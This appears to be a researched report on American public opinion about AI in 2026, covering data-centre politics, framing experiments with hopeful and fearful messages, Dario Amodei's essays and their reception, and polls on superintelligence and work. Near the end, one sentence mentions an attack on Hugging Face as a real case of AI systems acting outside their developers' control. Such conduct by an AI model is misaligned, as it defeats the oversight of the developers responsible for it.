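It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the Democratic victory. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But people often answer such questions by citing whatever the campaign was about. Voters also approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is better evidence of what they think because the measures had no candidate or party label attached.

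In The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among Democrats, 76% did not want a local data centre, compared with 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that the issue influenced votes. Alternatively, people who had already turned against Trump may have come to oppose data centres because he was promoting them.

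CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans at the polls opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Their view differed from their president's, but it rarely outweighed party when they chose a candidate. A safety campaign can therefore win over a majority of Republicans without worrying many Republican politicians.

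Some of those politicians changed position. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced during the campaign that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", and she won. Abbott might have lost anyway, given how badly his party did across the state. But a candidate facing angry voters would probably announce such a pause whether or not he believed in it, so the announcement gave Texans little reason to revise their opinion of him.

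## How optimism comes to be read as support for faster development

A person can believe that AI will cure diseases without wanting it built faster. But a listener who hears only about the cures may assume that the speaker wants faster development, and may come to want it too. This can happen in four steps. First, the message stresses benefits. Second, those benefits count for more when the listener forms an opinion of AI. Third, the listener infers what the speaker wants done. Fourth, people who gain from rapid development repeat the hopeful part of the message without the rest. Researchers have tested the effect of hopeful messages in several experiments, but the evidence on what listeners infer and what others choose to quote comes mainly from how people have read particular texts.

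### From a benefit to a recommendation

Political scientists who study framing often describe an opinion as a weighted sum:

attitude = sum of (weight × value) over everything the listener considers

The value is how good or bad a consideration seems, and the weight is how much it counts when the listener forms the opinion. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a listener rates the benefits of AI at +3 and the risks at −4. If each has a weight of 0.5, the attitude is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is slightly against AI. After a talk about cures, the benefits might have a weight of 0.7 and the risks 0.3. The attitude is then 2.1 − 1.2 = +0.9, so the listener now favours AI even though neither rating has changed. With these ratings, the attitude is positive whenever the benefits have a weight above about 0.57.

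A message can also change the values. A listener who learns about a promising treatment might raise the value of the benefits from +3 to +5, and with equal weights the attitude would be +0.5. A change in values will probably last longer than a change in weights, because people can remember a fact after they have stopped thinking about the message. Experiments often change both weights and values, since a text that stresses benefits usually tells some readers something new.

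A person can like AI without wanting it sooner. To hear optimism as support for faster development, a listener has to assume that the benefits require more powerful systems than those that already exist, and that hurrying won't put the benefits at risk. Speakers often leave both assumptions unstated, and the listener fills them in from clues such as who usually talks this way and what the speaker leaves out. Andreessen's manifesto combined a promise of abundance with a demand for acceleration, so a listener who knows it may hear the same demand in similar promises from other people. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect a cooperative speaker to say as much as the conversation requires. If someone describes ten benefits of AI and no dangers, the natural conclusion is that they don't think the dangers matter much.

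Some accelerationists argue openly that technology has been good for humanity, that AI is technology, and that good people should therefore support AI. The blogger Scott Alexander has mocked this kind of argument with an imaginary dam builder who answers a devastating criticism of his design by praising technology and the human spirit. Past dams may have done a great deal of good, but that doesn't show that this one will hold.

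In the weighted sum, the same benefit can count for or against regulation, so the model doesn't predict that optimism will turn people against it. A patient who thinks safety rules delay cures will count a possible cure against the rules. Another may fear that a disaster would set research back by decades, and count the same cure in favour of the rules. If both hear a moving talk about medicine, the cure gains weight for each of them and their opinions on regulation move apart.

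### A politician's speech in three countries

In an experiment reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most participants read a short statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". The balanced version called the future uncertain and described both possibilities. A control group of 3,304 people read no statement.

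The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and had them write two arguments for their answer. They also asked whether participants would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points. "No clear change" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

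| Participant's answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | no clear change |
| Supports tax credits for innovation | +3.3 | +3.6 | no clear change |
| Would sign any of the petitions | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |
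| Would sign the optimistic petition | no clear change | −3.4 | no clear change |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | no clear change | no clear change |

The optimistic statement affected people's arguments much more than their conclusions. This fits the idea that an opinion is a weighted sum of considerations. A hopeful speech makes people more likely to think of economic growth, but they still weigh everything else, so most people who add "AI is good for business" to their list end up with the opinion they would have had anyway.

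The petitions are a better test of whether optimism creates support for AI or merely reduces worry. The optimistic statement made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, but no more willing to sign the optimistic one. This reduced interest in restraining AI may be all a company needs if it mainly wants to avoid regulation.

Willingness to sign also overstates actual signing, since only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website. Of these, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match these signatures to the statements people had read. In a follow-up survey, even people who had chosen the optimistic petition expected the others to attract more signatures. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why a hopeful speech didn't recruit hopeful people, who may have seen little point in joining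 a small minority.

The statements also brought people with different starting opinions closer together. Before reading them, participants wrote a few lines about how automation and AI were affecting jobs. About 37% were pessimistic and 11% optimistic, while the rest were balanced or didn't know. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among the pessimists, while the pessimistic and balanced statements increased concern about job losses mostly among the optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the share who chose the balanced one rose by 3.9 percentage points after the optimistic statement and by 6.1 points after the balanced statement.

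Some narrowing is almost automatic, because someone who already shares a speaker's view has less room to move towards it. The invented politician also had no party, and party leaders in all three countries were saying little about AI at the time of the study. The result may not apply to American listeners in the autumn of 2026, who usually knew which side a speaker was on.

A more serious problem is that the optimistic politician described AI's benefits but also promised to "implement policies that promote automation and artificial intelligence" and not to let "misplaced fears" stop technological progress. He told participants that he wanted AI to advance, so they didn't have to infer it. The study therefore can't separate the effect of optimism from the effect of hearing a politician endorse AI and dismiss its critics. Separating them would require showing one group the benefits alone and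 another group the same benefits with the promises.

The question about intervention is also ambiguous, because subsidising AI is a form of intervention. The optimistic statement increased support for tax credits, so some people who answered yes may have wanted politicians to help the industry. If so, the drop of 2.6 points understates how far opinion turned against restrictions. But all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for a group of policies that included stronger regulation of AI and social media and breaking up large technology companies, which is evidence against such a turn. Some of these increases were borderline.

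The statements also concerned the economy rather than catastrophe. A speech about jobs may reassure people about their jobs without making them less afraid that someone will lose control of an AI system. In the American sample alone, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 5.7 points, while in Italy it made no difference, although the researchers report no significant differences between the countries overall. About two months later, a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

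### News articles and energy-saving buildings

An earlier American experiment tested an optimistic message that involved no politician. In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen surveyed 3,165 people, and they published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025. Some participants read an invented 426-word news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". The benefits it described were more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and personalised teaching. Others read an article of about the same length about harms in the same areas, such as students who never learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

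The positive article raised people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, and the negative article lowered them by 0.80. The positive article also increased support for developing AI further by 0.24 points, while the negative one reduced it by 0.67. The positive article had no significant effect on how important people thought federal regulation was, although Palm and colleagues had predicted that it would make them think regulation less important. The negative article raised the importance people gave to regulation by 0.21 points and made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. The positive article didn't make people less likely to agree with this.

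Readers who became keener on developing AI did not become less keen on regulating it. Comparing this result with the one for the invented politician's speech suggests that the promise to promote AI may account for some of the effect that a reader might attribute to optimism. The comparison is loose, because the two teams questioned different populations and asked about different things. Answers to "Should politicians intervene?" may also reflect what people think of politicians.

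The *Science Communication* results have two oddities. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This probably explains why the control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877. If impatient people have different views on AI, the three groups were no longer quite alike. Palm and colleagues also report identical effects, +0.24 and −0.67, on support for further development and on views about whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither oddity directly affects the finding on regulation, though a skewed control group could make it less clear.

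*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a much narrower promise on 2,142 Americans. The positive text described how AI could save energy, particularly in buildings, and the negative text described the electricity AI consumes. Half of each group saw the text attributed to a scientist and half to a journalist, which made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised ratings of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points and the negative text lowered them by about 29.

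The effects on support for policies were much less even. Among people who had read the positive text, support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by about 15 points, while support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies fell by about 4 points. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even in a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless list lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages in their summary. The negative text increased support for regulation by about 5 points, but the evidence for that effect is only slightly stronger.

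These readers seem to have responded sensibly to a text about efficient buildings. They became much more willing to subsidise such buildings, but drew at most a weak conclusion about how strictly the government should treat AI companies, which is a separate question. A speaker who promises a particular product may therefore gain support for it without much reducing support for safety rules.

But the same experiment showed some spillover. People who had read about energy-saving buildings said they were more likely to pay for a chatbot subscription, by about 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group very different technologies together under the name "AI". A hospital that advertises software for reading scans could therefore also improve the reputation of the far more general systems that safety advocates worry about. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support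 for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. Someone who supports "socially good" AI may not want companies to race towards superintelligence, but may not clearly distinguish between the two either.

A single hopeful sentence about AI had little effect on support for it in a survey experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021). *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Some read that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brought many dangers and could end humanity, and a third group read both sentences. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the fearful one, 2.55 after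 both and 2.50 in the control group. The hopeful and fearful groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

Bingaman and colleagues also added pictures to some of the texts. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with images of the household assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the fearful sentence appeared with images of killer machines from films. An advertisement that promises progress may therefore work better if it also shows a familiar, harmless product.

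In all of the experiments with longer texts, the negative message usually changed opinions more than the positive one did. One exception is shopping, where Brodeur and colleagues found that their positive text made people more interested in AI-enabled appliances, while their negative text didn't make them less interested. Companies have good commercial reasons to publish hopeful messages even if those messages don't change anyone's mind about regulation.

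### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Experimenters can keep their texts short and one-sided. A real message from a well-known speaker is usually longer, and people interpret it using what they already know about the speaker. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who was already known for talking about the dangers of AI, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on what AI could do "if everything goes right". He writes in it that people sometimes conclude from his talk of danger that he is a pessimist or a "doomer", and that they are wrong.

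Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. First, he expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks, so it makes more sense to talk about the risks. Second, he worried that an AI company praising AI would sound like a propagandist or seem to be distracting people from the dangers. Third, he dislikes grandiosity, particularly from company heads who talk as if they were prophets leading humanity to salvation. Fourth, he thought talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take the whole subject less seriously.

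The second reason shows that Amodei expected listeners to ask why a company was telling them good news, so he rarely told them any. But a listener who hears only warnings from Anthropic may decide that the company sees nothing worth building, which would make its business hard to understand. Amodei wrote the essay partly because he thought that fear alone would not motivate people and that they also needed "something we're fighting for", an outcome in which everyone is better off.

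Amodei's main forecast is about medicine. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of AI systems that work as scientists. He thinks they could design experiments, invent new methods and direct human assistants or laboratory robots. In his account, more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes. Small numbers of unusually able people make these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so he expects more able researchers to make many more of them. He concludes that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

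The essay is an unbalanced conditional message. Its first paragraph describes the risks as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. If that is true, anyone who wants the benefits should want the risks dealt with first. But nearly everything that follows assumes that someone has already dealt with them. Amodei had good reason to write it this way, since it is hard to describe a good future in detail while repeatedly stopping to discuss how it might fail. But the reader spends perhaps an hour on the benefits and a minute on the condition, so the condition has a very small weight in the weighted sum.

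Some passages could also help an accelerationist. Amodei complains that rules and bureaucracy slow down clinical trials unnecessarily. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks it should arguably have taken them two. A reader who already believes that regulators cause deaths could quote this against AI laws. But rules on testing medicines and rules on testing AI models have different purposes, so a person can consistently think that the medical rules are too strict and the AI rules too weak.

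In a later part on peace and governance, Amodei recommends that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation. Readers who concluded that he wanted democracies to build powerful AI quickly weren't misled by the hopeful tone, because he explicitly recommended it.

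Amodei's account of science gives accelerationists less support. He argues that AI will often have to wait for things that intelligence can't hurry, such as growing cells, animal studies and trials in people. He is very sceptical that even brilliant AI could achieve a century of progress in a year. If he is right, making AI much more capable beyond a certain point would bring cures forward only a little. An accelerationist could fairly reply that a one-year delay in building the first capable systems would still postpone everything that depends on them.

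### What readers took from the essay

EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, an enthusiastic review, praises the essay's "joyful visions" and says Amodei believed many of them "could begin to materialize as early as 2026". Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and his forecasts were for the 5 to 10 years after it arrived. The review kept the earliest date and left out the uncertainty. This looks like an honest simplification, and the word "begin" makes it defensible, but it shows how a hopeful message can lose its qualifications.

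Safety-minded readers were more suspicious. In an online discussion of the essay, one complained that Amodei had written at length for a broad audience about AI's benefits, while Anthropic had published nothing comparable on extinction. This reader claimed that the word "extinction" didn't appear on the company's website or on Amodei's own. On this view, the essay could be misleading even if every sentence was sincere, because Amodei had chosen which of his beliefs to explain well. The reader linked the essay to the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that AI's supporters in Silicon Valley were doing a bad job of convincing ordinary people that it would be good for them. The reader suspected that Amodei was trying to make a more convincing case.

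The accusation of selective sharing is partly right. Anyone who first encountered Amodei's views through the essay would have learned far more about cures than about extinction. But another participant pointed out that he had signed the 2023 extinction statement and had raised existential risk in written testimony to Congress. Others noted that the essay deliberately set aside the problem of making AI do what people want. An essay can reasonably have one subject, so the complaint is stronger when it concerns everything the company had published.

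Within days, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute published a reply that objected to the plan rather than the tone, calling the proposed coalition's strategy a "delusion". He argued that a race between the democracies and China would be suicidal because nobody knew how to control the systems it would produce. He preferred "tool AI", controllable systems built for particular tasks, which he thought could provide many of the benefits. He was rejecting one of the assumptions that link the benefits to faster development, that people must build something smarter than themselves to get the cures.

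No well-known accelerationist seems to have published a detailed response to the essay, so it isn't clear whether any of them took it as support. Amodei was not writing specifically for them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, he recalls wanting to give people something inspiring to fight for, and says that accelerationists and safety advocates had both "oddly" failed to do this. His claim about accelerationists is surprising, because their best-known manifesto is almost entirely inspirational. Perhaps he meant that it inspired only people who already agreed.

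The second essay covered the dangers that the first had left out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a sequel and reported Amodei's worry that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier writing and thought it was for readers who knew the basics and were willing to listen because of who Amodei was. But the essays came out 15 months apart. People who followed Amodei closely could put them together, but someone who read only one would have a good idea of only his hopes or only his fears.

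Critics who suspect a sales pitch can find one in both essays. The reader in the online discussion saw one in the hopes of the first essay, much as Tangermann saw one in the warnings of the second.

### Optimists who want rules

At most, the experiments show a small shift away from restraint, and even the groups that read hopeful messages leaned towards regulation. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 61% of participants still wanted politicians to intervene after reading a politician who promised a better future and dismissed the fears about it. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, average support for regulating AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100, was about 42 in the control group and would be about 37 after the positive text.

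Supporting both the development and the regulation of AI is not new. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports a University of Delaware survey from March 2020 in which most Americans supported developing AI, few wanted to ban it, and a majority favoured regulating it. Since both groups were majorities of the same sample, at least some people must have wanted both development and regulation. More recently, the Annenberg Public Policy Center has found people who are optimistic about AI and want more regulation of it.

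Optimism about AI's benefits and concern about its risks can support each other. Someone who thinks AI is an overrated fad has little reason to expect cures or catastrophes from it, while someone who thinks it will be as powerful as its developers claim has reason to expect both, and may want regulation because there is so much to lose. This would limit how much optimistic messages reduce support for regulation, since a listener who is impressed by what AI could do for medicine may also wonder what it could do in the wrong hands.

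Amodei belongs to this group. He imagined a century of medical progress in a decade and later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", called on the whole industry to slow down. He has also written that governments need to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" to deal with the risks and opportunities of AI, and that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

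## Which promised futures people want and believe

A hopeful message can also fail because listeners don't want the future it promises, or don't expect it to arrive. In 2026 surveys, Blue Rose Research asked Americans whether they would like the futures that AI companies describe as success, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans where they expected AI to do good.

### The Blue Rose poll

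Blue Rose, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), published on 28 November, reports the main results. Among respondents, 65% disliked the idea of a world without work, 20% liked it and 15% were unsure. While 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. In the same survey, 58% said they would push a button to prevent AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

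Teslo points out that people were rejecting "AI gone right", since many in the industry hope for a world where machines do the work. She combines this with an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. By the industry's own account, then, the public is running that risk for a future most people dislike. She thinks this would justify a pause if the unpopular future follows directly from building AI at the present speed. Her argument works well against people who promise a world without work but less well against those who promise cures, and she limits her conclusion to the social and economic side of the vision.

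The percentages depend on what respondents pictured, since "a world without work" could mean permanent unemployment to one person and a well-paid early retirement to another. But Blue Rose got a similar answer when it asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. According to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, younger people and non-voters were the most attracted by the freedom to pursue their own interests, but even in those groups fewer than 30% thought such a world would be a good thing.

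The button question probably exaggerates how many people want AI development to end. It doesn't let people choose a slowdown, pushing the button requires no sacrifice, and, unless the question says otherwise, the button would stop Chinese developers as well as American ones. In the CBS News poll two months earlier, where people could choose to slow development instead, very few wanted to stop it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 55% called slowing AI a good thing and 13% a bad thing. That 55% is close to Blue Rose's 58%, so many of the people who would push the button may only want a slowdown.

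At least 14% of respondents (59% minus 45%) rejected a world run by superintelligent AI but did not say they wanted no such systems at all. A promise of powerful AI under human control might still appeal to them.

Blue Rose has faced criticism over its wording before. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, attacks the firm's March survey as a Democratic messaging exercise. Respondents had to choose between helping workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Few people would choose the second option, whatever they thought about AI policy. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose emphasised the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful over an almost even split on AI's future (44% optimistic, 41% pessimistic).

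ITIF is right about the forced choice, and readers should be cautious about the same firm's exact percentages from November. But ITIF dismisses the 69% as an answer about science fiction, although several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. A speaker who promises superintelligence needs to know what people think of it, and people's views of AI in general are a poor guide to that.

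In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes people who readily use AI but are far less comfortable with it making decisions about them.

### Where people expect AI to help

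The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. Medical research was the exception to this pessimism. The center asked about seven areas in that survey and six more in June and July. The table shows a selection of these areas and omits people who expected equal good and harm or weren't sure.

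| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact | Asked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | February–March |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | June–July |
| Government effectiveness | 24% | 31% | February–March |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | February–March |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% | February–March |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | February–March |
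| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | June–July |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | June–July |

Most people in both parties also believe the medical promise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans expected AI to benefit medical research. Only 13% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans expected it to have a positive impact on the economy. A speaker who promises growth is therefore promising something that most people in both parties doubt, especially Democrats.

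In the same spring survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. By the summer, the figures were 80% for Democrats and 58% for Republicans, although chance could explain both changes. The spring figure for independents is unreliable because it fell from 72% to 61% when the center later expanded the group to include people who had named no party.

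Among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it, 53% thought the level of regulation about right, and 4% thought it excessive. Only 84 respondents were this optimistic, so the margin of error on the 43% is about 14 points. If we include those who expected a somewhat positive impact, about 45% of 238 respondents wanted more regulation, with a margin of error of 8 points. It seems safe to say that a large minority of optimists want more regulation, which is consistent with the experiments in which hopeful texts did little to reduce support for it.

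### Three objections to a promised benefit

Annenberg asked what people expect and Blue Rose asked what they want. A listener who is unmoved by a promise may also think that somebody else will get the benefit. A rough formula keeps these objections apart:

value of a promise = chance that it happens × chance that it reaches me × how much I would like it

Credibility helps a speaker only if the audience wants the thing promised. Suppose a woman rates a cure for her illness at +10, thinks scientists have a 60% chance of finding it, and thinks she would then have a 50% chance of getting it. Multiplying the three numbers makes the promise worth 3 to her. If she learns that her insurance would probably pay, and the 50% becomes 90%, the promise is worth 5.4. Suppose a man rates a world without work at −5 and thinks it has a 20% chance of happening, in which case it would certainly reach him. The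 promise is worth −1 to him, and a persuasive speaker who raises his estimate to 80% makes it worth −4.

Disbelief is the simplest objection. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives and liberals alike doubted an optimistic script's promises about health and longevity. The 57% in Annenberg's survey who expected "a positive impact on medical research" had a modest expectation, which a few useful drugs would satisfy. People can expect that and still doubt that AI will end most disease within a decade.

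A March poll by Climate Power (2026), a climate campaign group, provides the best evidence that people expect others to get the benefits. Respondents who expected AI to harm the American economy outnumbered those who expected it to help by 9 points. The gap widened to 20 points when the question was about their own community's economy. Among Trump voters, it widened from 3 points to 15. Respondents were slightly less pessimistic about the number of jobs in their own area than in the country as a whole, so the wider gap doesn't simply reflect more pessimism about their area. Some apparently expected national growth that wouldn't reach them.

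Blue Rose's larger survey suggests that sharing the gains from AI broadly might reassure such people. Asked who should own the robots and AI systems in a world without paid work, respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share. Even more wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public, and Trump voters also preferred broad sharing to private ownership. But people may doubt that anyone will arrange this. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), the March survey that ITIF criticised, 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

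In the same survey of 12,000, more people wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay everyone a basic income, though middle-aged respondents and consistent Democratic voters were more open to the income. Ramamurti concludes that Americans value the dignity and purpose of a job, beyond the pay. People who feel this way don't want a world without work, even if its wealth is shared fairly and the guaranteed income is generous.

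Teslo's explanation makes the boundary less clear. She thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage their labour now gives them over employers and institutions, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment. If she is right, people dislike the idea of a workless world partly because they expect to have no way of insisting on their share once nobody needs them. Someone might likewise prefer a guaranteed job to a basic income because a future government could cut the payments. Researchers could test how much of the objection concerns work itself with a survey experiment in which one description of a workless world promises a secure and generous income and the other gives no details about income.

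People can also be impressed and repelled by the same abilities. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 66% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. More respondents expected it to improve life for the average person (45%) than to make it worse (35%), so this unease isn't a rejection of scientific progress.

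### Does AI have a messaging problem?

Renbarger writes that by April 2026, industry leaders facing a political backlash were worried that they had "painted the wrong picture" of AI. On this view, executives have talked too much about lost jobs and extinction, and people would be friendlier to AI if they heard more about what it could do for them. In a related complaint, ITIF accuses Blue Rose of ignoring economic research on how more productive technology raises living standards.

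Opinion can change, as it did among readers of Palm and colleagues' invented article about AI's benefits. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Hostility also varies by country. Renbarger cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 38% of Americans were excited about new AI products, compared with 84% of people in China. But Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, attributes Chinese enthusiasm partly to trust that politicians will protect people. Only 31% of Americans were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, and an advertising campaign by AI companies is unlikely to raise that number.

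The opposing view is that people have understood the message and dislike it. In the spring survey, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Shawn Patterson of the Annenberg Public Policy Center said of the survey that Americans "are paying attention" and "what they see concerns them". Using AI hasn't removed the concern either. Rutgers researchers found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in their latest survey. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

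In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer results, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 9% of non-users. In the spring, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users had been hopeful about medical research. On jobs, however, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected harm. People who like AI may use it more, so the comparison can't show that using it made anyone hopeful. It does suggest that unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the fear of losing work, since heavy users are almost as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs.

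Using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone what its makers are planning, though, and many respondents may never have heard a careful case for a world without work. Some of the people building AI describe that world bluntly. Teslo recounts an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and depend on government welfare. He agreed that people should be angry with him and other developers. A listener who believed him would seem to have no misunderstanding for a better message to correct.

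Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critic's essay from November 2026, argues that companies ask the public how to adjust AI but never whether to build it. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," it says of the attempt to replace people with machines. The essay responds to an Axios report that many at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had always argued that democratic processes should govern AI. His reply addresses the fear of being ruled by machines, which 59% of Blue Rose's respondents shared, but not the complaint that the public was never asked whether to build AI.

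Another executive, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, changed the promise itself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and called for technology that gives all humans greater agency. This is much closer to what Blue Rose's respondents said they wanted. Wang added that such technology would probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path", conceding that the companies would have to change what they build as well as how they describe it.

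## How a warning's tone and the danger it names change its effect

Fear makes people rate a danger as more serious, but whether they act on it depends partly on whether they believe in a remedy. In 2025, Americans were readier to act on messages about AI that named jobs and children than on messages that named extinction. The attack on Hugging Face may have changed that since, by giving people a real case of AI systems acting outside their developers' control.

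### Threat and efficacy

In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small or remote. Otherwise they judge efficacy, meaning whether a proposed remedy would work and whether people could carry it out.

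Frightened people try to deal with the danger if they see a good remedy, for example by looking for information or getting a vaccine. If they see no remedy, they try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, calls the first reaction "danger control" and the second "fear control". It also distinguishes response efficacy, the belief that the remedy works, from self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out.

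A doctor who frightens a smoker can also hand over nicotine patches, but a voter who hears that AI might kill everyone can't take any comparable precaution at home, because the remedy is a law or a treaty. To act, the voter has to believe that the rules would restrain the companies, that politicians could pass them, and that one more phone call or petition signature would help. The liberals in the Engagious focus groups who doubted that the government could enforce AI rules lacked the first of these beliefs. The extinction statement of 2023 contained no remedy, so Witte's model would predict that some readers were alarmed by it and then put it out of their minds.

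*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) applies Witte's model to AI, suggesting that people become afraid when they see a serious threat and no way of coping with it. But it also notes that tests of the model had produced no clear proof.

### Whether fear backfires

The model implies that a very frightening message with a weak remedy could make people less willing to act than if they had heard nothing. The largest review of the evidence, by Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues, found no sign of this. It combined 127 papers on experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

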